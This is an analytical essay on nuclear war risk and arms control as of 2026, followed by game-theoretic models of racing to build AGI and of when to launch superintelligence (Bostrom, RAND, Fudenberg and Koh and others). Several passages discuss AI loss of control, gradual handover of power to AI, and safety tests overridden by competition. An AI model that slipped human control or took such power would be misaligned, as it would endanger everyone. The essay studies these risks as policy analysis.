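| 5% | 40% | 92% | 14 | 20 | 2% |

The 2% figure comes from David Gross, an American physicist who shared the Nobel Prize in 2004 and has been campaigning on nuclear war. He told Ghose in *The chances of you living 50 years are very small* that it was "not a rigorous estimate". He had doubled older estimates of 1% a year because arms control treaties had lapsed and there was now a major war in Europe. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’* (2026), he credited the 1% to "serious experts" without naming them. According to the online magazine Mahabahu, he told a meeting in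 Lindau, Germany, that it came from William Perry, the US defence secretary in the mid-1990s.

The 2% therefore seems to rest on the judgement of one well-informed former official, doubled by the judgement of a physicist. It may still be right, and Gross admitted that he would like a solid estimate. In both interviews he also gave about 35 years as the expected or mean lifetime, but that is the half-life, and the mean is 50 years. The press release from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026) used the right term, quoting him as saying that "the half-life of civilization is 34 years". That figure still assumes that any nuclear war would end civilisation, which is doubtful for a war fought with a few dozen weapons.

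A larger survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, produced lower estimates. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, or about a quarter of a percent a year. Superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, gave a median of 1%. These figures exclude smaller nuclear wars, so they contradict Gross less than they seem to.

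The historical record makes a steady risk of 5% a year hard to believe, but it is weak evidence for choosing between 2% and 0.1%. The risk also isn't steady, since it jumps in crises and governments can lower it. Gross would like it to be 0.1%. Even a 2% yearly risk comes to less than 8% over a four-year term, so a leader who looks no further ahead will see much less reason to act than a citizen who hopes to live another fifty years.

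### What agreements added

Fear of retaliation gives a government a strong reason not to attack. But it doesn't prevent false alarms from faulty satellites, and it makes brinkmanship work, because a government can pressure a rival that fears war by raising the risk of one. The United States and the Soviet Union both had selfish reasons to reduce these dangers, and they tried to do so through agreements.

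During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took about twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The next summer the two governments set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other at once of any nuclear accident or unexplained incident that could lead to war. These were the easiest agreements to reach, because neither side gave up any weapons and neither wanted the other to misread an accident. The 1971 agreement is still in force, according to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant.

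The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited each side's missile defences to two sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and in 1974 the two sides reduced this to one site. Even a selfish country could accept these limits, because missile defences are most useful after one's own first strike, so each country had more to fear from its rival's defences than to gain from its own. The treaty also removed one reason for building more missiles. The United States withdrew from it in 2002.

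SALT I, which the two countries signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, froze the number of their missile launchers, and each promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to count them. It didn't limit warheads, and both countries went on to put several on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing. START, signed in 1991, required both countries to cut their arsenals and allowed inspectors to visit missile bases. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and also allowed inspections.

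In Fearon's terms, inspections partly solve the problem of private information, since a government that doubts its rival's word can still believe its own inspectors. They help less with commitment, because a country can always leave a treaty, although the other side at least gets a warning. It is hard to tell how much the treaties reduced the risk of war. The world had around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, but the end of the Cold War would surely have brought some of those cuts without any treaty.

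The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a broader bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Members also get help with peaceful nuclear technology. A country can have selfish reasons to join, because it may prefer a world where neither it nor its neighbour has the bomb to one where both do. This is a trust game, and international inspections make it safer for each country to go without the bomb. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

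### What is left in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Before the treaty expired, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits temporarily if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant, the United States wasn't interested because it didn't want limits on its arsenal while China was expanding its own. Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast. Those six months are over, and Kommersant describes the two countries as having neither a formal treaty nor an informal understanding on arms control.

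In March, Emmanuel Macron announced that France would expand its arsenal and stop publishing its size, as reported in VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Moscow says any future talks must also take account of British and French weapons.

The American position reflects a real difficulty. Suppose each of three powers insists on having as many warheads as the other two combined. If the United States has as many as Russia and China together, and Russia has as many as the United States and China together, then China must have none. All three can get what they want only if they all have zero. Gross may be thinking of something similar when he says that, with three or more nuclear powers, mutual assured destruction has no "fixed point but disaster". But the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings press release gives no derivation, and the claim seems too strong if it is about deterrence.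 To deter an attack, a country needs enough hidden weapons to retaliate, and three or even nine countries can all have those at once.

On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. Their joint statement contained no steps to limit arsenals or manage the risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also suggested a crisis-communication mechanism for the three countries. That is probably the most promising idea from the meeting, since none of them would have to give up any warheads.

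Such talks have a poor record, however. China dropped its nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting in November 2023 because of American arms sales to Taiwan, and the United States broke off its dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The five recognised nuclear powers had affirmed the Reagan–Gorbachev formula only weeks before that invasion. Governments tend to suspend these talks to punish each other when relations are bad, which is when misunderstandings are most likely.

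The NPT review conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had warned beforehand that the treaty might lose its credibility if the conference failed again. Afterwards he called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). He had written four compromise drafts. By the last, he had removed a call for a successor to New START, criticism of countries that were expanding their arsenals, and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

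Iran was the final obstacle. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the United States was ready to accept the fourth draft and blamed Iran, "a prolific Treaty violator", for blocking it. Iran's representative replied that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked his country, which had none. Other governments without nuclear weapons may conclude that they need them. Gross said in Lindau that nine more countries were considering nuclear weapons, though the press release doesn't name them.

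Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the nuclear powers they were wrong to expect other countries to keep their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they didn't disarm. The treaty remains legally binding, and its members will next review it in 2031.

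## Is racing to build AGI a losing bet for the racer?

Staying out of a race to AGI doesn't protect a country from a rival's system, so a country that holds back may still expect a loss. Racing could be a better bet than holding back, even if it looks far worse than a world where nobody races.

### The case for racing

The best-known statement is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" and thought that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in a race with China. He hoped for first-mover advantage, the edge over rivals gained by building AGI first, and dreaded that a rival would get it. Later statements have the same mixture of hope and fear. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning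 the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Amodei still saw pushing forward as the only option at the start of 2026.

In the preprint *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reduce the case for racing to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while rivals don't will have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else; a country's safety depends heavily on who gets that lead; and some rival is already racing or probably will.

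Supporters of racing argue that slowing AI down might also slow safety work, because safety researchers learn most from advanced systems and such systems might eventually do much of the work themselves. They also argue that if AI starts to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become too large for anyone to close.

Whether all this makes racing worthwhile depends on what racing changes. Suppose that winning is worth *V* to a country, that a rival's victory costs it *L*, and that a catastrophe, such as a great war or loss of control, costs it *D*. Racing raises the country's chance of winning by *w*, lowers the rival's chance by *f*, and raises the chance of catastrophe by *c*. A selfish country should race when

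*wV* + *fL* > *cD*.

Let *V* be 100, *L* 500 and *D* 1,000. If racing raises the country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and cuts the rival's from 30% to 10%, the left side is 20 + 100 = 120. Racing is then worthwhile as long as it adds less than 12 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A government that thinks foreign domination is as bad as catastrophe would accept up to 22 points.

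The numbers are invented, but critics of racing need to show more than that AGI is dangerous, since the rival's project brings some of that danger anyway. They need to show that racing adds a lot of danger or does little to stop the rival from winning.

### The danger in the prize

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show that the premises used to justify racing also count against it. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that the advantage would be decisive only if capability grew too fast for rivals to keep pace. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or rivals could still threaten to retaliate.

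But a nuclear-armed rival that believes this has a reason to attack before the system is finished, like the declining power in Fearon's account of war. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

Whether a strike makes sense for the rival depends on how likely it thinks the project is to lead to domination. Suppose it rates domination as a loss of 500 and a wider war as a loss of 1,000. It thinks a limited strike has a 20% chance of escalating into that war and, if it doesn't escalate, a 60% chance of stopping the project. If *q* is the chance that the project would lead to domination without a strike, the rival's expected loss is 500*q* if it waits and 200 + 160*q* if it strikes. Striking is better only when *q* is above 59%. A rival with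 mild worries about American AI would leave the data centres alone, but one that agreed with Aschenbrenner might attack them.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the racer might escape this danger and reject them all. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would do, but the argument for racing assumes that states do understand. The racer might try to keep its project secret, but the project would be too large to hide. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, but then the racer could easily lose.

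Their first rejection seems too quick. An American government can fear Chinese AGI without believing that Beijing shares Aschenbrenner's view of it, because China might build powerful AI for commercial reasons and only later discover its military uses. Until then, China would have little reason to bomb anyone. But advocates of racing can't easily rely on a rival's ignorance while publicly promising military superiority. Amodei, for example, looked forward to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

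The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control. They add that theorists expect control to be hardest during the very fast progress needed for decisive advantage. This is a good argument that losing control would be very bad, and a reasonable one that the risk rises with the advantage sought. But they don't say whether the risk is closer to 1% or 50%, and a state would need some such estimate to judge whether racing is worth it.

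Their third danger is to liberal democracy. An AI that lets a government dominate other countries would give the people who control it enormous power at home, and a race would require them to build it quickly and in secret. American citizens would count that as a loss, but an authoritarian government wouldn't, nor would an American official who expected to be among those in control.

### How much would the winner win?

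Katzke and Futerman accept that the winner of a race to AGI would dominate, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum eventually question this. Advanced AI might not overwhelm a country whose AI is one step behind, even though it may well overwhelm a country that has only today's systems. If capability came in numbered levels, they suggest, dominance might require being at level 30 while everyone else is at level 15.

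Several things make such a lead hard to get. Followers can copy a leader, for example by training their own models on its outputs, or steal from it. When the preprint appeared, observers generally rated AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means withstanding the most determined operations of the best-resourced states. A state that saw itself falling hopelessly behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres. Military power may also depend on having huge numbers of drones and other weapons, and factories take time to build even with excellent software.

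The usual reply is that AI systems will improve AI systems, so a small lead will quickly become a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that progress this fast would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that lost control of its AI would not dominate other countries.

The two papers partly undercut each other, because a rival has less reason to start a war to prevent dominance if dominance is unlikely. But taken together, the assumptions that make winning the race more valuable also tend to make the race more dangerous.

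Neither paper rules out a middle case in which AI, like earlier general technologies, gives a country a large economic and military edge without letting it dominate. Developing AI quickly would then be in the country's interest, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count that as racing, because it has no finishing line. Katzke and Futerman likewise distinguish a race to superintelligence from keeping a general technological lead, which they describe as the dominant aim in American politics. Their arguments therefore leave out much of the actual competition between the United States and China.

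### How much danger does racing add?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks: loss of control, misuse of obedient AGI by a group that wants to rule, preventive war, smaller disruptions that accumulate until they cause collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each do what their users ask. Even a perfect technical method for making AI follow its makers' intentions would directly address only the first. The others depend on laws, treaties and institutions, whose development nobody can speed up at will.

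If each of the five risks has a 5% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is 23%. If racing raises each risk to 7%, that chance rises about 8 points to 30%, and the country in the example should still race, because its limit is 12 points. If racing doubles each risk to 10%, the chance of at least one rises 18 points to 41%, and the country should not race. The preprint gives no probabilities, so a reader who accepts all five risks still can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The risks also may not be independent, since learning that loss of control is unrealistic might make misuse more likely.

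The paper explains how racing would raise the risks. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. Safety tests also lose most of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one. Racing could also weaken nuclear deterrence before AGI arrives. Better intelligence analysis might reveal where missiles and submarines are hidden, fast autonomous weapons might destroy command posts, and leaders might have less time to decide whether an alarm is real.

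Their other main point is that racing provokes rivals. A country that races gives others a reason to fear its victory, and may persuade them that nobody will agree to slow down. Suppose the rival in the example responds by speeding up, so that its chance of winning falls only from 30% to 25%. Even if the racing country keeps its own 20% chance, the benefit of racing drops from 120 to 45, and racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 4.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

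In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no AGI race had started. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and companies published many of their best models. Their view is harder to defend in late 2026, with Alibaba's chief executive openly aiming at superintelligence, though a race between companies isn't yet a race between governments.

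The preprint is weakest on what to do if a rival races anyway. The authors take no position on a rival that is certain to race, because they consider that certainty unrealistic. But their illustrative payoffs favour racing in that case, with 1 for a country that races and 0 for one that doesn't. At one stage they set the payoffs for racing alone and for mutual restraint both at 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing would still do as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a selfish government would have no reason to hold back. Restraint becomes the better reply to a rival's restraint only after they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation brings benefits of its own. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but these adjustments change the order.

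### The 97% risk

The people who run countries will die of old age even if their countries survive, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that this changes the bet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make AI risk a serious subject, so many readers were surprised to see him defend taking enormous risks. He compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die without some radical advance in medicine.

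He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence goes well, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

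(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97%. With only 20 extra years, for a total of 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom also considers the case where life after AGI is both longer and better. If it is twice as good, each year of it counts double, and the limits rise to 99% and 67%.

The 97% limit depends heavily on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. People often value later benefits less, which economists model with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life 50 years away is worth less than a quarter of a year now. With a constant risk of death, the value of a life is then 1 divided by the sum of the death rate and the discount rate. An ordinary life expectancy of 40 years is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18.2 years, and one of 1,400 years is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or about 32.6. The limit therefore falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6,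 or about 44%.

Bostrom uses discounting to decide when to launch, not to revise the 97%. The last three rows below apply his assumptions to a different choice, between launching now and never launching, so they are not his results.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if people then live 1,400 years | If they then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 97% | 33% |
| Life twice as good after AGI | 99% | 67% |
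| 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 72% | 58% |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 61% | 47% |

Diminishing returns means that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, under which doubling the amount of life multiplies its value by about 1.67 rather than 2. Even the most cautious of these limits is higher than most people would accept for a medical procedure they could safely refuse, but a limit of 15% would justify very different decisions from a limit of 97%.

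### How long to wait

Never launching is not the only alternative to launching now. If safety research is making progress, people can wait for a better chance of survival, although some of them will die before the launch. Bostrom adds up the years people live before the launch and the years they can expect after it, counting only those who survive both the wait and the launch itself. He then finds the launch date that makes the total largest. If *p* is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, the best wait in years is

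(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The formula gives these waits, in years, with no discounting and no difference in the quality of life:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | launch now | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | launch now | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
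| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Risk at which waiting stops paying | 69% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

In the model, if safety work cuts the risk of AGI killing everyone by 10% a year, people should wait until that risk is down to 19%. Another year of work would then remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 81% chance of a long life if AGI had been launched. The loss from waiting is therefore also about 2 points. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting gains little, and people in the model launch at a 69% risk.

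With a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress in reducing it, a 3% discount rate lengthens the optimal wait before launching AGI from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because distant centuries count for less. If life after AGI is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and adding diminishing returns raises it to about 8.4. With the same discount rate and rate of progress, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching while the risk is above 34%, since waiting a little makes people more likely to reach that future.

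These waits are modest partly because Bostrom's model has 2.5% of people dying each year. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The model's rate is higher because it gives everyone the same constant risk of death instead of one that rises with age. If the present death rate continued, the best wait in the same example would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. But people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older, so the best wait is probably somewhere between the two.

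How long to wait also depends heavily on the assumption that success would let people live to 1,400. If it gives them only 20 extra years, the best wait in the example is 19.5 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%.

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AGI first exists, when researchers can study the real system, and then slows. In many of his cases, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He also models safety tests and finds that people do better if the launch date depends on the results. These plans would be of little use to a developer who can't pause because a rival is close behind. Bostrom says the leading developers are months apart, which leaves little time for safety work unless rivals pause as well.

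The best date for AGI varies from person to person. With the same 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, the formula gives a wait of about 1.3 years for someone with 12 years to live and 12.7 years for someone with 60. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want AGI sooner than people who are young and comfortable. He thinks this strengthens the case for speed if society gives extra weight to the worst off.

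### Objections to Bostrom's sum

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper counts only people alive now, though much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number who might live later. He also objects that Bostrom measures well-being instead of asking people what they want. He guesses that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, which Häggström finds "shockingly elitist". Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

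Häggström mentions cases in which the paper recommends launching immediately despite a 95% risk. In the basic model, that happens only if safety work reduces the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. This makes the recommendation less alarming, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent.

Several other critics argued online that ordinary people want their children to live and humanity to continue, even if they won't be there to see it. Bostrom replied that he was working out what follows from one moral view at a time, and wouldn't defend this one as the whole truth. The paper does consider love for children and grandchildren, but he thinks younger people's wish to save their parents roughly cancels it out. He also pointed out that governments usually care about an even narrower group, since they give little weight to foreigners.

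That last reply is a fair description of governments. The claim that family love cancels out is less convincing, because it compares only people who are already alive. A grandmother who cares about her grandchildren's children has a reason to wait, and nobody has a matching reason to hurry for ancestors who are already dead. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that would lengthen the wait from 9.4 to about 19.6 years and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

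Some objections hold even for someone who cares about nobody else. The model allows only two outcomes from launching, a very long life or immediate death. But a few people might gain control of superintelligence and keep the medicine for themselves, or keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than dying. If only one person in ten received the long life and the others carried on as before, the average gain would be far smaller, and the limit in the simple model would fall from 97% to about 77%.

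Critics also asked why medicine couldn't extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing, or in preserving people so that later doctors could revive them, would justify waiting longer. But he thought medical progress had been slow and preservation faced formidable social obstacles. His paper models the effect of a sudden fall in death rates but doesn't estimate how likely one is, and that probability matters a good deal to a 30-year-old deciding whether to gamble on superintelligence.

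### What if the prize is only money?

Most arguments for AI are about growth rather than living for centuries. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones imagined a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but each year has the same chance of killing everyone. The planner's best choice depends very strongly on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

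Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for one more year adds 10% to all later consumption but puts all later life at a 1% risk. The gain is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, so people should run the AI for now. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, so eventually they should stop running it.

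If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should stop after 40 years, with a total risk of 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, further growth is worth less to people who are already rich, and they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

Jones also found that the planner should accept far more risk if AI reduces ordinary deaths. That explains why Bostrom's limits on acceptable risk are so high. He compares the years of life people could lose with the years they could gain, so it hardly matters that each increase in wealth is worth less than the last.

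### Who loses by racing

For a state, racing is a losing bet if its rivals would hold back in return, because it gives up a safe stalemate for an advantage that may not exist. It probably is too if superintelligence would bring the dominance Aschenbrenner expects and rivals believe this, since they would then have the strongest reasons to attack. Racing can still be worthwhile for a state whose rival will race regardless, provided that the state's own effort adds little to the danger and lowers the rival's chance of winning. Neither Katzke and Futerman nor Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that this case is impossible, though they give good reasons to doubt anyone who claims to be in it.

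Whether launching AGI now is a good bet for an individual depends on whether the alternative is launching later or never. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50% risk today and safety improving by 10% a year, launching now gives an average of 700 years of life, launching after 9.4 years gives about 910, and never launching gives 40. So even someone who accepts the 97% limit loses about 200 years on average by rushing. If success would add only 20 years, launching now gives an average of 30, which is worse than never building AGI.

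A selfish person has the most reason to hurry to build AGI if they have little time left to live, expect a cure for ageing, and don't discount the future. The three presidents who met in Shenzhen in November 2026 were 73, 74 and 80 years old.

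## When is it in each rival's interest to hold back on AGI?

A state that expects its rival to race regardless may do better by racing too. The rival faces the same problem, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Several researchers have modelled this as a game, but they disagree about which game it is, mostly because they make different assumptions about what would follow a pause and how much harm rushing would do.

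### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented the first formal model. In it, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

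In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

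Suppose that there are *n* teams, that capability ranges from 0 to *m*, and that nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

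*s* = *m* / (*e* × *n*).

If this value is 1 or more, self-interest alone leads every team to take full precautions. That happens when enmity is at most *m*/*n*, so restraint is in each team's interest when rivals don't hate each other much, there are few of them, and capability matters more than cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster when *m* is 1.5, meaning that the most capable team's advantage over the least capable is worth 1.5 times as much as dropping every precaution.

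| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Knowing how far ahead the leading team is makes the race more dangerous. If everyone can see that the leader is ahead by 0.2, the follower can draw level by choosing a safety level 0.2 below the leader's. With full enmity, the follower will do this unless the leader's safety level is 0.2 or lower, so the leader accepts an 80% chance of disaster to stay ahead. The closest races are the most dangerous, and teams that can't tell how close the race is have less reason to lower their safety levels.

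Knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous when each team chooses once and can't react, because all it can do with the knowledge is gamble. Transparency is useful when teams can still respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, and secrecy does harm. A firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to cheat on a slowdown.

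The effect of the number of rivals has held up better. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### When haste costs more than it wins

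Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose how careful to be, but politicians usually argue about whether to speed up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models the choice to speed up. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them will build AGI first and get *A*. The other gets *B*, which is smaller but still positive because it can use AGI too. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected damage from misuse, loss of control or war.

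Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and costs it *c*. It pays when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Let *A* be 100, *B* 20 and *x* 20%. The left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the game changes when the cost of haste passes 24. Each number in the table below is one country's payoff.

| Cost of haste | Both keep to baseline | Accelerates alone | Keeps to baseline alone | Both accelerate | Stable |
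|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 | Both accelerate |
| 40 | 60 | 44 | −4 | 20 | Both keep to baseline, or both accelerate |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the cost is 10 and a trust game when it is 40. Katzke and Futerman also see the race as a trust game.

Mutual acceleration is stable in both rows, however large *c* is. A country whose rival has already accelerated bears *c* whatever it does, so accelerating too gains it 24 and adds no danger. In Tan's model, a disaster cost that both sides share has no effect on the choice at all. In Abraham and colleagues' game the cost still matters, because restraint is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival will accelerate is below 1 − 24/*c*. That threshold is 40% when *c* is 40 and 90% when it is 240, so a country that fears the damage more can hold back with less faith in its rival.

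The paper then extends the game to many rounds. In each round AGI arrives with some probability, and if it doesn't, both countries collect a return on the AI they have so far. Repetition may not make restraint much easier to sustain if each country must fix its pace in advance. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round and a cost of 10, mutual restraint is stable only if it earns each country about 1.6 more per round than speeding ahead alone would. This condition seems hard to meet, since a country that spends heavily on AI would normally expect higher returns before AGI arrives.

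Retaliation helps more. Suppose both countries follow a "grim trigger" strategy, keeping to the baseline until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If the returns along the way don't depend on pace, a country that accelerates first gains only one round's head start, so restraint holds when *c* is greater than 24 times the chance that AGI arrives in that round. If that chance is 10%, *c* only has to exceed 2.4, compared with 24 when the countries choose only once. A country that would face a Prisoner's Dilemma in a one-time choice could therefore still do best by keeping to the baseline.

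But the same formula implies that restraint weakens as AGI gets closer. With a cost of 10, the threat works only while the chance of AGI in each round is below 42%. If researchers expect a breakthrough within months, the next round may well be the last, and nobody could punish a rival afterwards. The threat also works only if each country would notice the other accelerating.

Fudenberg and Koh study a version in which restraint means keeping pace with safety research rather than stopping. Firms can advance without risking a shared disaster until they pass a safety threshold, which moves forward steadily as safety research improves. Beyond it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, the threshold advances at half the top speed of development, and the yearly risk beyond it is constant. Keeping pace with the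 threshold then cuts growth to 5%, but both firms are better off doing so if the risk is above about 5% a year.

It is harder to say whether the rivals would actually hold back, because each also wants to be ahead of the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis of profit-maximising firms, only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are stable in a middle range, and only pacing is stable when the danger is high. Faster safety research widens the range in which pacing is stable, because firms give up less by waiting for it. But racing remains a possible outcome even when safety research moves almost as fast as development. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

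### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues address this question most directly, asking when self-interest favors a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. Four quantities describe the situation. The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control, *C*, is measured in units of the prize for a safe win, so *C* = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the less the result of the race depends on who is ahead and who cuts corners.

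A state that pauses builds superintelligence safely if it wins. A state that races and wins does so safely with probability *s*, which the authors set at 0.85, and otherwise causes a disaster for both. So the expected payoff to a state with safety level *s*₁, facing a rival with safety level *s*₂, is

P(win) × [*s*₁ − (1 − *s*₁)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*₂(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*₂)*C*].

Racing raises a state's chance of winning. Two equal rivals that make the same choice each win half the time, but with σ at 0.1, a state that races alone wins 82% of the time.

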